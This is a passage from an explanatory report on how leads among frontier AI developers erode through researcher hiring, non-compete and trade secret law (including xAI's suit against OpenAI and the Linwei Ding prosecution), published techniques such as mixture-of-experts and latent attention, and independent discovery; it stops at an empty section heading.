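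A lead can attract researchers. Axios reports that when they choose an employer, they weigh its computing power and its chances of leading the field as well as its pay. In the catch-up equation, this adds to *β*, the extra progress a leader gains from being ahead. Hiring can therefore raise both the rate at which followers learn and the advantage they have to overcome, and the published figures do not show which effect is larger. Some people who leave a large developer directly help neither the leader nor its followers. Jeff Dean, DeepMind's chief scientist, left in August 2026 to found a start-up with three senior colleagues, and a start-up needs its own compute before it can compete.

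Companies near the frontier also hire from universities, which can widen their lead over everyone who relies on published research, because they gain the researchers' knowledge and the researchers publish less. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, compared authors whose papers a leading AI conference accepted with similar authors whose papers it rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top technology firm within one to three years by 2 to 6 percentage points. Those who moved then published less, which reduced the number of public AI papers by about 1,000 a year. A study of 42,000 AI researchers, summarised by the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago, found that those who left academia permanently for industry wrote 65 percent fewer papers a year on average.

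## Non-compete clauses, trade secret suits and prosecutions

The main legal tools for delaying a researcher's next job or stopping a rival from using stolen files require companies or governments to prove different things.

| Tool | What the claimant must prove | What a court can do |
|---|---|---|
| Non-compete clause | The contract is valid and the new employer is a rival | Keep the employee away from rivals for some months |
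| Trade secret suit | The defendant wrongly acquired, disclosed or used a secret | Order the return of files, delay a start date, award damages |
| Prosecution | The defendant stole a secret deliberately, beyond reasonable doubt | Imprison or fine the thief |

A non-compete binds everyone who signed one, including people who take nothing with them. Trade secret suits and prosecutions require a secret, meaning commercially valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. US law lets a competitor discover the same information independently or work it out by examining a product.

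### Contracts that delay a move

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters in California, where non-competes are almost always unenforceable. An 1872 statute voids any contract that restrains a person from a lawful profession, trade or business, with narrow exceptions such as the sale of a company. Since 2024, the state has applied the rule to contracts signed elsewhere too. An engineer can therefore leave Anthropic and join OpenAI immediately. To keep staff, employers mostly rely on shares that vest over several years, which make it expensive to leave early. The US Federal Trade Commission adopted a nationwide ban on non-competes in 2024, but a federal judge in Texas struck it down before it took effect.

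British courts will enforce a non-compete if it protects a legitimate business interest and goes no further than necessary. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind, which is based in London, had six-month non-competes for some of its British staff and twelve-month ones for some senior researchers, and that it kept paying them during that time. Nando de Freitas, who had left DeepMind and later joined Microsoft, wrote that someone from DeepMind contacted him every week to ask how to escape.

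The protection an old employer gets from a waiting period depends on the size of its lead. Suppose it leads the new employer by *L* months and the researcher has to wait *D* months. On arrival, the researcher's knowledge is *D* months old, and the new employer is where the old one was *L* months earlier. The researcher is therefore *L* − *D* months ahead of the new colleagues. If the lead is six months, a six-month wait reduces that advantage from six months to zero.

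This assumes that both companies follow the same path, which they don't quite do. A company as advanced as DeepMind could still learn about methods it had never tried, and practical skill goes out of date more slowly than knowledge of the latest technique. Researchers may also know about work that their old employer has not yet released. Still, most of DeepMind's rivals are within a year of it, so a twelve-month wait should remove much of the value of recent discoveries. DeepMind can hire from California without any wait, although some people may be put off joining because they would have to wait a year before moving to a rival.

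The British government has considered shortening these waits. In November 2025 it published a working paper whose options included a complete ban, a ban for people below a salary threshold, and a limit on length. Comments closed in February 2026. Under a three-month limit, a recruit from a company with a six-month lead would arrive with knowledge still three months ahead of the new employer's. The former employer could recover some of the lost time with a longer notice period, keeping the employee on full pay but away from work. The three-month limit that a previous government announced in 2023, but never enacted, would not have restricted this practice.

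China's labour law allows non-competes of up to two years for senior and technical staff if the employer pays compensation. California's rule is therefore unusual among the main centres of AI development.

### Non-competes and innovation

The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts* (1999) that California's rule helped Silicon Valley overtake its main rival, the technology cluster along Route 128 near Boston. Massachusetts courts enforced non-competes, so engineers there moved less and took less knowledge from firm to firm. In Gilson's account, each company would like to bind its own staff while hiring freely from others, but if every company bound its staff, knowledge would stop circulating and they would all lose. California's statute prevented this because no company there could enforce a non-compete against its staff.

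A comparison of two regions can't rule out other explanations. In *The Case for Noncompetes* (2020), the legal scholars Jonathan Barnett and Ted Sichelman attributed Route 128's decline largely to changes in the computer industry, as personal computers displaced the minicomputers that Massachusetts firms made. They also argued that the law differed less in practice than on paper, because Massachusetts courts enforced only reasonable clauses and Californian employers had other ways to keep staff. They defended non-competes because a company may spend less on research and training if its staff can take the results to a competitor.

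Economists have since tested the idea on more than two regions. *Innovation and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*, by Matthew Johnson, Michael Lipsitz and Alison Pei (2023), compared patenting in every American state that changed its rules between 1991 and 2014 with patenting in states that did not. An average-sized increase in enforceability led to 16 to 19 percent fewer patents over the following ten years, with each patent weighted by how often later ones cited it. Large companies invested more, as Barnett and Sichelman's argument would predict, but not enough to make up for the loss of job moves and new firms. *Innovation through Labor Mobility*, by Kate Reinmuth and Emma Rockall (2023), found that an average increase in enforceability cut patenting by 13 percent. Both studies rely on changes in state law, so their agreement is weaker support than two unrelated tests would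 give.

Patents are also a poor measure of progress in frontier AI. To get one, a company has to publish its method, and US courts reject patents on abstract ideas that merely run on an ordinary computer. A patent on a training method is hard to enforce because outsiders can't see how a rival trained its model. Developers therefore have good reason to keep their best methods secret, and those methods never appear in patent counts. Google patented the Transformer, and its rivals built on the design anyway. Rules on non-competes may also change the number of patents without changing the amount of invention, because secrets are less safe when staff can leave freely, so a company might patent something it would otherwise have kept secret. Weighting patents by citations helps to discount worthless ones, but it can't account for unpatented inventions.

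An estimate of lost innovation, even a correct one, is not enough to work out how non-competes affect a lead. In the catch-up equation, the lead stays the same if the leader's and the follower's own research both slow by 13 percent. Non-competes lengthen the lead by reducing the catch-up rate, *φ*. With the earlier illustrative figures, cutting *φ* from 2 to 1.6 would lengthen the lead from 3 months to 3.75. Nobody has measured how much of the catch-up rate at frontier developers comes from hiring.

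### xAI's case against OpenAI

Californian companies that can't use non-competes have to rely on trade secret law. Courts in some other states accept the "inevitable disclosure" argument that a former employee in a sufficiently similar job can't avoid using the old employer's secrets. Californian courts reject it. The law firm Beck Reed Riden's analysis *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* explains that accepting it would in effect turn ordinary employment contracts into non-competes. In California, a company therefore has to show that somebody actually acquired, disclosed or used a secret.

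Elon Musk's xAI found out how demanding this is. Eight of its engineers and executives left for OpenAI in the summer of 2025. xAI alleges that two of them, Xuechen Li and Jimmy Fraiture, copied its source code around the time they accepted OpenAI's offers. It sued Li first, and its *Complaint* (2025), filed on 28 August, accuses Li of breach of contract, misappropriation of trade secrets, unlawful access to computer data and fraud.

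Days after Li was sued, his lawyer conceded at a hearing on 2 September that the judge would issue a temporary restraining order, but worried that parts of it could force Li to give evidence against himself in a possible criminal case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). The order barred Li from any role at OpenAI until xAI had confirmed that its confidential material was deleted. OpenAI then withdrew its job offer. Li has denied wrongdoing, and the case was still active in June 2026.

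xAI sued OpenAI itself in September 2025. It pointed out that several of the leavers had talked to the same OpenAI recruiter over Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and had downloaded xAI material while negotiating their offers. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 but let xAI try again. She wrote that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). Even if Li and Fraiture had copied the code, nothing in the complaint indicated that OpenAI had told them to.

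xAI's lawyers had an understandable objection, which Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend* reports. They said they could not have evidence of OpenAI's encouragement before discovery, the stage at which each side has to hand over relevant documents. But a suit reaches discovery only if the complaint already contains facts that make the accusation plausible. This spares companies from having to open their files to every competitor that loses staff to them. It also means that a company that did encourage theft, and did so discreetly, could escape.

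The restraining order made xAI's case harder, because Li never started work at OpenAI and xAI could not argue that OpenAI had used his knowledge on the job. xAI's amended complaint relied instead on a presentation Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. It alleged that OpenAI wanted secrets about xAI's Grok 4 model because OpenAI lagged in the reinforcement learning techniques Li understood.

Lin dismissed the suit again on 15 June, this time without permission to amend. The Next Web's *Musk's trade secret case against OpenAI is dead* (2026) reports that she found xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal secrets, or even that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so. Employers routinely ask candidates about earlier projects. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) quotes Lin as writing that, if such questions were enough, employers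 could face liability "any time they inquire about a candidate's past work".

Lin also distinguished receiving a secret from acquiring one. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, the federal law on which xAI relied, a company misappropriates a secret by acquiring, disclosing or using it. Lin held that acquisition requires active conduct, as Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas* explains, so an interviewer who merely hears a secret that a candidate volunteers has not broken the law by listening. Building the secret into a model would be use, which the Act covers.

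Apple's July 2026 suit against OpenAI may test the same distinction, though it concerns consumer hardware, not AI models. Apple alleges that OpenAI's chief hardware officer, a former Apple employee, told Apple staff to bring designs and prototypes to their interviews. That would be the kind of active request that xAI could not point to. OpenAI says it has no interest in other companies' trade secrets.

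xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. OpenAI, for its part, has asked Lin to make xAI pay more than $1 million in legal costs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*. To win them, it has to show that xAI sued in bad faith, a much higher bar than showing that it was wrong.

### Why use is hard to prove

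If xAI's case had reached trial, xAI would have needed to prove that its secrets ended up in OpenAI's products. In ordinary trade secret cases, outsiders can often see signs of such use. For example, a salesperson leaves with a customer list, and the new employer starts calling those customers. In one software case that Beck Reed Riden describes, the two companies' products had the same bugs, which the defendant could hardly have introduced without copying code.

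A language model's answers seldom show whether its developer used stolen trade secrets. A stolen method for scheduling a training run, for example, might make the run cheaper without leaving a trace in the answers. Even with full access, a court might struggle to determine how much one piece of code contributed to a model's abilities, because the people who build these models do not fully understand how they work.

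Courts can sometimes infer copying from how quickly a rival develops its technology. WeRide, a self-driving car company, sued a rival founded by its former chief executive. The rival showed advanced driving abilities ten weeks after another former WeRide employee's last day, and WeRide's expert said nobody could have developed them independently in that time. The rival had also mounted its radar in the same unusual place as WeRide, which the stolen code would have required. In 2019 the court ordered a preliminary injunction.

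Catching up quickly is weaker evidence of theft in frontier AI, because followers often do so within months for other reasons. DeepSeek released R1 about four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, and a court would have trouble telling a stolen method from a good guess about how o1 worked. The companies best placed to use a stolen method also have large research teams, so they can plausibly say they would have found it anyway.

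### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

Trade secret theft is easier to prosecute when investigators can find the copied files. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on the systems that connect thousands of AI chips into one supercomputer. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he copied text and screenshots from internal documents into the Notes app on a work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. He moved 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages. The government said that 105 of them contained trade secrets about Google's own chips, its systems built on Nvidia's chips, and the software and network cards that let the chips work together.

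During the same period, a Chinese start-up called Rongshu hired Ding as its chief technology officer. He later founded his own company, Zhisuan, and told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. The Wire China reports that Google's security staff questioned Ding about uploads in early December 2023, accepted a signed statement that he had deleted the files, and closed the case. They acted three weeks later because someone outside Google told them about a public pitch he had given in Beijing. Ding had pasted the text into notes, which removed the labels that Google's monitoring software looked for.

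In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* calls it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. To prove economic espionage, prosecutors must show that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the seven espionage convictions for lack of evidence but upheld those for theft, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

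The problem was timing. At an earlier hearing, reported in Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*, Chhabria pointed out that Ding had finished uploading by April 2023. The evidence of plans to work with Chinese state bodies came from that September and October. Ding did download the files to a personal computer in December, after those plans had taken shape, but Chhabria doubted that prosecutors had presented the download to the jury as a separate theft.

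The files' value to a competitor is also doubtful. Prosecutors argued that they would let a rival "skip huge parts of the design process" for a system that had taken Google more than ten years to build, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). A defence expert found it very implausible that anyone could use them to replicate even part of the system. The prosecution offered no evidence that Ding sent the files to anyone or opened them after uploading them. Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

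The defence also argued that Google had protected the information poorly, since more than 160,000 employees could open many of the documents, some carried no confidentiality notice, and some of the information was already public in patents. The jury still convicted. A developer that shares its methods widely among its own engineers may work faster, but more people can then copy those methods, and it is harder for the developer to show that it took reasonable steps to keep them secret.

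On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports restitution of nearly $190,000 and a fine of $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives the fine as $25,000. Either fine is tiny compared with the cost of a frontier training run. In an earlier case, a judge sentenced Anthony Levandowski to 18 months for taking a file from Google's self-driving car project before joining Uber. The US Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced* puts the loss at up to $1.5 million. President Trump pardoned Levandowski in January 2021.

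On 19 October 2026 the US government sanctioned Ding's company and its financial backers under a 2023 law on the theft of American trade secrets. VOA Chinese's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) lists the five as Zhisuan, the start-up investor MiraclePlus, two of its funds and a company that one of those funds owns. Americans may no longer invest in them or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds. The sanctions could make Chinese investors more careful about founders who boast of Google's technology. But prosecutors had portrayed MiraclePlus partly as another victim, alleging that Ding passed off a video of Google's technology as his own work in his application and invented a reference from a Google vice president. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret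 theft*.

### Skill and memory

In August 2022, Rongshu's chairman asked Ding to tell colleagues about Google's internal library, and asked whether it was confidential. Ding replied that the documents were confidential, but that knowledge was not once a person had left the job. Legally, he was only partly right. A former employee may use general skill and experience anywhere, but a specific secret remains a secret when someone memorises it, and an engineer who reproduces a confidential design from memory can be liable.

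In practice, Ding was nearly right, because memory leaves little evidence. Google's logs recorded thousands of copied pages, but no log records what an engineer remembers. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, judges also may not bar someone from a job merely because of what that person knows, and they need evidence of threatened misappropriation before they restrict the job at all. xAI got its order against Li because it had evidence of copied files.

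Employers have the most trouble policing what former staff remember about failed experiments. Trade secret law can protect knowledge of what does not work if that knowledge is valuable and its owner has kept it secret. But when a recruit advises a new employer against an experiment, the advice leaves no code for a court to compare, and the old employer would probably never find out.

Skills don't always transfer well between employers, which gives a leader some protection even without the law. Someone who has worked on one part of a very large system may depend on colleagues and software at the old company. One recruiter said a Chinese company worried that Google's engineers might struggle elsewhere because Google built so much of its own infrastructure. Investors later turned Ding down because his pitch left too many technical points unexplained.

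The law works best against the theft of large files such as source code and weights. Even then, investigators have to act before the thief leaves the country. The FBI searched Ding's house and took his passport on 6 January 2024, after he had resigned and the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

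## Papers, technical reports and the retreat from publishing

AI developers have given away many methods that trade secret law would have let them keep, including the Transformer, which Google published in 2017.

A good paper explains an idea and gives evidence that it works, usually by comparing it with the best earlier method. The evidence can save a rival more work than the idea does, because researchers have far more ideas than they have the compute to test. Many papers also give the model and training settings. *DeepSeekMoE* (2024), for example, lists the number of layers, the batch size and the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) for models of three sizes. Some authors also release their code.

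Authors usually leave out the training data, failed variants and much of the engineering. Moonshot showed that Muon, a publicly known rule for adjusting weights, works in very large models. *Dion3* (2026) attributes this partly to chance. Earlier versions of two common software libraries happened to store models in a layout that suited Muon, and later versions dropped that layout. Moonshot's design also consisted mostly of small matrices, which limited the extra arithmetic Muon requires. A company with a different design could follow Moonshot's paper exactly and still find Muon too slow. *Motif 3* (2026), from a South Korean developer, describes three engineering problems with using Muon at scale, although the team could take a remedy for unstable training directly from Moonshot's work.

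### Mixture-of-experts layers

In an ordinary neural network, every weight takes part in processing every word, so a larger model costs proportionally more to run. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, described a way around this while working at Google. Their mixture-of-experts layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a gating network that chooses a few of them for each word. If *E*<sub>i</sub>(*x*) is the output of expert *i* for the input *x*, and *G*<sub>i</sub>(*x*) is the weight that the gating network gives it, the output of the layer is

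*y* = Σ *G*<sub>i</sub>(*x*) *E*<sub>i</sub>(*x*)

The gating network sets all but the few highest values of *G* to zero, and the computer skips the experts whose values are zero. A model with a thousand experts can therefore run only four of them for each input.

The basic idea of a mixture of experts dates from 1991, but nobody had made it work well at this scale. One difficulty was that the gating network kept sending work to the same few experts, which then improved faster and were chosen even more often. Shazeer and colleagues added a penalty for uneven use. The least compute-intensive of their large models beat the best published result on a standard language test with 6 percent of the computation, after the same number of passes through the training text.

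Google's researchers kept publishing about the technique, and others experimented with it. It became common in leading open-weight models only after the French company Mistral described its Mixtral model in January 2024. That same month, *DeepSeekMoE* proposed using more, smaller experts, plus one or more that are always active. DeepSeek-V3, released that December, had 671 billion weights but used only 37 billion of them for each token (a word or fragment of a word), according to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025). DeepSeek had also largely replaced Google's penalty with its own way of balancing the experts. Meta adopted mixture-of-experts layers for Llama 4 in April 2025. Moonshot's newest model chooses 16 of 896 experts for each token, according to Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*.

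### DeepSeek's latent attention

Attention is the part of a Transformer that uses information from earlier text. For each earlier token, the model stores a key, which it uses to calculate the token's relevance, and a value, which holds the information to pass on. These keys and values take up more space as the text gets longer and can fill a chip's memory. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains that earlier remedies saved memory by storing fewer keys and values, but lost some accuracy.

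DeepSeek introduced another remedy, latent attention, with DeepSeek-V2 in May 2024. The model compresses the keys and values for each token into one short list of numbers and stores only that list. It learns during training how to compress them and how to recover what it needs. DeepSeek-V3 has 128 attention heads (copies of the mechanism that work in parallel), each with keys and values of 128 numbers. Ordinary attention would therefore store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in every layer, while DeepSeek-V3 stores 576.

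Moonshot openly based Kimi K2 on DeepSeek's design and enlarged it to a trillion weights, according to ByteByteGo's *The Architecture Behind Open-Source LLMs*. Other developers also built on the design, and some adopted DeepSeek's next technique, sparse attention, in which the model attends only to about 2,000 earlier tokens chosen by a small scoring network.

| Technique and first publication | Later adopter | Date | Lag |
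|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts layer, Google, January 2017 | Mistral (Mixtral) | January 2024 | 7 years |
| | Meta (Llama 4) | April 2025 | 8 years |
| Latent attention, DeepSeek, May 2024 | Moonshot (Kimi K2) | July 2025 | 14 months |
| | Mistral (Mistral Large 3) | December 2025 | 19 months |
| | Zhipu AI (GLM-5) | February 2026 | 21 months |
| Sparse attention, DeepSeek, September 2025 | Zhipu AI (GLM-5) | February 2026 | 5 months |
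| | Tencent (Hy4 preview) | August 2026 | 11 months |

These lags include more than the time it takes to copy a technique. Zhipu adopted latent and sparse attention together, so its lags of 21 and 5 months mainly reflect when it redesigned its model. Developers rarely change the basic design of a model they have already trained. They may also have no use for a technique until their models are large enough, which is probably why mixture-of-experts layers spread so slowly.

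Raschka, in *Attention Mechanism Distribution*, found latent attention, DeepSeek's method of saving memory, or a close variant in 24 of 101 models. Eight other companies, in China, France, India and South Korea, developed 19 of the 24, and no American company developed any of them. Most of the 101 models used a simpler memory-saving method that Google researchers had published, so rivals did not adopt DeepSeek's method automatically. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may use latent attention in their closed models, but outsiders can't check. DeepSeek also released code and weights, so its papers only partly explain the spread.

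### How other developers matched GPT-3

Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022) examines how the ability to build an entire model spread. It covers nine models, starting with GPT-3, which OpenAI published in May 2020. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months later, but did not publish its paper on Gopher until December 2021. Anyone relying on the public record would therefore have thought DeepMind was about 19 months behind. Meta finished the first successful deliberate copy of GPT-3, OPT-175B, in May 2022, which Cottier counts as a lag of 23 months.

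Cottier ranks compute as the biggest obstacle for developers trying to match GPT-3, followed by expertise in training large models. Publicity about what GPT-3 could do helped them most, followed by compute from sponsors and then free software for large-scale training. Costs also fell quickly. Cottier estimates that OpenAI's final training run cost $12 million and Meta's only $1.7 million, partly because Meta had newer chips.

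DeepMind and Google already had the compute, data and engineers to build a model like GPT-3. Cottier thinks they had not realized how useful such a model would be, or how predictably larger ones would improve. After OpenAI demonstrated both, DeepMind and Google built their own. They did this without GPT-3's code or weights, which OpenAI had not released.

The details in the GPT-3 paper were more useful to smaller teams. Cottier estimates that knowing all of GPT-3's settings would save a developer about 8 percent of the compute needed to reproduce it, with a plausible range of 1 to 20 percent. EleutherAI, a research collective with little money, based its settings on GPT-3's and saved perhaps a month. The lack of public training code delayed EleutherAI by about two months but Meta by only two weeks, because Meta could more easily write its own.

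Cottier also estimated that if OpenAI had kept quiet about GPT-3 and the scaling research behind it, another developer would have discovered one or the other about six months later, with a range of one to 18 months. A six-month delay is long compared with most current leads. But the estimate relies on judgment about one episode, and Cottier warns that many of the study's figures could be wrong by a large factor. OpenAI would also have found it hard to keep quiet about GPT-3 while selling access to it, which it began to do within weeks of the paper.

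### Less detail from the leaders

In late 2022 Cottier estimated a 70 percent chance that the three leading developers, then Google, DeepMind and OpenAI, would publish less. OpenAI did so within months. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) withholds the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method, citing competition and safety. By contrast, OpenAI had published GPT-3's size and settings.

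The report still gave rivals useful information. It confirmed that GPT-4 was a Transformer and that OpenAI had refined it using human feedback. It also explained how OpenAI predicted the result of the main training run from much smaller ones. Engineers trained small models with different amounts of compute *C*, measured each one's error *L* at predicting text, and fitted the curve

*L*(*C*) = *aC*<sup>*b*</sup> + *c*

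where *a*, *b* and *c* are constants. The curve accurately predicted GPT-4's error, although none of the small models had used more than a ten-thousandth of its compute. A rival thinking of spending $100 million on a training run could take some comfort from that. The US government had also tried to separate safe disclosures from dangerous ones in the Smyth Report, its 1945 account of the atomic bomb project.

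Google DeepMind kept publishing openly for longer. In 2022 it produced 12 percent of the world's most-cited AI papers, according to figures from the start-up Zeta Alpha reported by Sifted, a news site about European technology. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had introduced stricter internal reviews and a six-month embargo on some strategically important papers about generative AI. The report cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Nolan adds that the rules made it harder to publish work that revealed weaknesses in Google's products. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing.

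An embargo on a paper works much like the waiting period in a non-compete. If it lasts longer than a rival's lag, that rival will learn little from the paper. But the embargo achieves much less if rivals would have waited until their next redesign to adopt the method anyway, as Zhipu seems to have done with latent attention.

In 2026 the best descriptions of large models come from developers of open-weight models, most of them Chinese. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) cites Moonshot's technical report on Kimi K3 for the model's size (2.8 trillion weights, 104 billion of them active for each token) and its mixture of attention layers. DeepSeek published a technical report on V4, but *HydraHead* (2026) cites only a blog post for Alibaba's Qwen 3.5. Raschka's gallery lists the size and design of Meta's October 2026 open-weight model. The gallery's 101 models include some that OpenAI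 and Google released openly, but none of the closed models that compete for first place. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish long documents about those models, mostly on test results and safety.

Chinese developers are open mainly about design. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of disclosure. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged only 30, despite releasing weights, and companies in general disclosed least about their training data and compute. DeepSeek had reported that it trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens using 2.788 million hours of chip time, but not which texts it used. A rival can copy the published design but still has to assemble the training data itself.

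The average score on the index fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. OpenAI lost 14 points, Meta 29, Mistral 37, Google 6 and Anthropic 5. Wan and colleagues revised the questions and added companies, which may explain part of the fall. Many of the questions also cover topics such as usage policies and environmental effects, and disclosures on these would not help a competitor build a better model.

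### Whether leads grew afterwards

Leads don't seem to have grown after 2023, as they should have if papers were the main channel between developers. After GPT-4's first year, the top position began to change hands every few weeks, open-weight models stayed within months of the frontier, and rivals matched OpenAI's o1 even though no paper had explained its method.

Late in 2025, after Google had restricted publishing, its Gemini 3 model overtook all its rivals and OpenAI declared an internal emergency, according to Fortune (2026). By August 2026, Google was behind again. Secrecy can't make up for a delayed model, though Google might have fallen further behind if it had published more.

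Comparing leads before and after 2023 gives only weak evidence about the effect of papers, because so much else changed. Developers spent far more on compute, and more of them had experienced staff. Followers could download stronger open models and train on the outputs of closed ones. The leaders may also have stopped publishing because rivals were getting closer, in which case small leads were a cause of the secrecy. Chinese developers were also publishing detailed reports during this period, so the total amount of useful public information may not have fallen.

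Secrecy could slow a follower's catch-up without changing the gap, if extra compute speeds up the follower's own progress at the same time. In the earlier example of the catch-up equation, the leader gains 14 points a year, the follower's own progress is 7 points a year, and a catch-up rate of 2 produces a gap of 3.5 points. Suppose secrecy cuts the catch-up rate to 1.6, while extra compute raises the follower's own progress to 8.4 points a year. The gap is then (14 − 8.4)/1.6, which is still 3.5 points. Without the secrecy, it would have shrunk to 2.8.

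### Why some developers still publish

Researchers want their peers to see their work, and publications help them get their next job. A company that forbids publishing may therefore have to pay more or accept weaker candidates. Tom Hurd, the founder of Zeki Data, told Nolan that DeepMind's recruitment worsened as it tightened its publication rules. DeepMind's share of the research and engineering hires that Zeki tracks in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49 percent in 2022–23 to 18.6 percent in 2025–26.

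Some scientists joined DeepMind for its open-ended research, but current and former staff also mentioned better pay elsewhere, low morale and the shares on offer at companies about to go public. OpenAI and Anthropic, which keep their main training methods secret, have been hiring much faster. Zeki estimates that research and engineering staff grew by about 97 percent a year at OpenAI and 152 percent at Anthropic, compared with 27 percent at DeepMind, although both started from a smaller base. Secrecy seems to put off some researchers, but it has not stopped companies with strong models and valuable shares from recruiting.

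*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2024) lists the research and engineering staff by name, with an asterisk beside those who had already left. The list gives the people on it credit and proof of what they worked on, but recruiters at other companies can read it too.

A lab that publishes its methods can benefit when outsiders improve them. Within a year of DeepSeek-V2, other researchers had worked out how to convert existing models to latent attention. Zhipu and Tencent later reduced the computation needed for sparse attention by letting several layers share one selection of tokens. DeepSeek can use such results without running the experiments itself. When DeepMind's restrictions on publishing became public, the chief executive of Iris.ai, a European AI start-up, warned more broadly that they would stifle innovation. That may be true of the field as a whole, but it may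 not be a good reason for DeepMind to publish, since its rivals would share the benefits.

Each company would like to read its rivals' papers while keeping its own methods secret, a problem similar to the one Gilson describes with non-competes in Silicon Valley. The leader has the most to lose by publishing. Epoch AI notes that many of the most important advances, including scaling laws and reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google. A follower gives up less, because the leader may already have its best methods, and a good paper can attract users and recruits and improve its reputation. But the leader can read those papers too, so the Chinese developers' openness may do more to keep them level with one another than to bring them closer to the frontier.

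## Independent discovery of the same technique

A rival may discover a secret method without learning how it works from the developer that had it first. Outsiders can easily confuse independent discovery with the other routes by which a method spreads, because in every case a second company has the method some months after the first.

| Route | What the second developer learns from the first | What would block it |
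|---|---|---|
| Leak | The method | Guarding staff, files and papers |
| Reconstruction | Hints about the method | Saying less and hiding how the product works |
| Spurred discovery | Only that the goal can be reached | Hiding the result |
| Unprompted discovery | Nothing | Nothing the first developer can do |

A discovery counts as independent whether or not another developer's work prompted it, because the second developer still has to find the method. The work of the academic team that nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2 is better described as reconstruction, because DeepMind had outlined the design at a conference before the team built its own version.

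### How often discoveries happen twice

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries, including calculus, that two or more people had made separately. They argued that an invention becomes almost inevitable once the knowledge it builds on exists. In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton reported on 264 such cases, of which 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three and 17 had four. He thought independent discovery was even more common than these cases suggested, because scientists often abandon a project when somebody else publishes first.

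Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, compared Merton's figures in 1963 with a simple model of chance. Suppose many people could find a technique, each has a small chance of doing so, and one person's success doesn't affect another's. If the expected number of finders is *μ*, the actual number follows a Poisson distribution. The chance that nobody finds the technique is *e*<sup>−*μ*</sup>, and the chance that exactly one person does is *μe*<sup>−*μ*</sup>. Among the techniques that somebody finds, the share with at least two finders is therefore

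1 − *μe*<sup>−*μ*</sup>/(1 − *e*<sup>−*μ*</sup>)

Suppose the number of developers who find a technique follows a Poisson distribution with mean *μ*. The probability that a technique found by at least one developer is found by two or more is then about 5 percent when *μ* is 0.1, 42 percent when it is 1, and 69 percent when it is 2. A mean of 2 could describe twenty developers who each have a one-in-ten chance of finding the technique.

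In this model, discoveries with three discoverers should be *μ*/3 times as common as those with two. Merton found 51 cases with three and 179 with two, which implies a *μ* of about 0.85 and would mean that a little over a third of discoveries happened more than once. With that *μ*, he should have found fewer than one case with six discoverers, but he found eight. Evidently some discoveries were much easier to make than others, or historians were more likely to notice those with many discoverers. The lists also depend on how similar two findings must be to count as the same discovery.

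AI developers fit the model's assumptions poorly. Their researchers trained in the same university departments, read the same papers and use the same chips and software libraries. When a new chip makes a method affordable, it does so for all of them at about the same time. Their discoveries are still independent in the sense used here, because they didn't learn the technique from each other, but their chances of finding it rise and fall together. Suppose *μ* is 0.2 for half of all techniques and 1.8 for the other half. The average is still 1, but the share of found techniques with at least two finders rises from 42 to 55 percent, and the share of all techniques that nobody finds rises from 37 to 49 percent.

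### From o1 to R1

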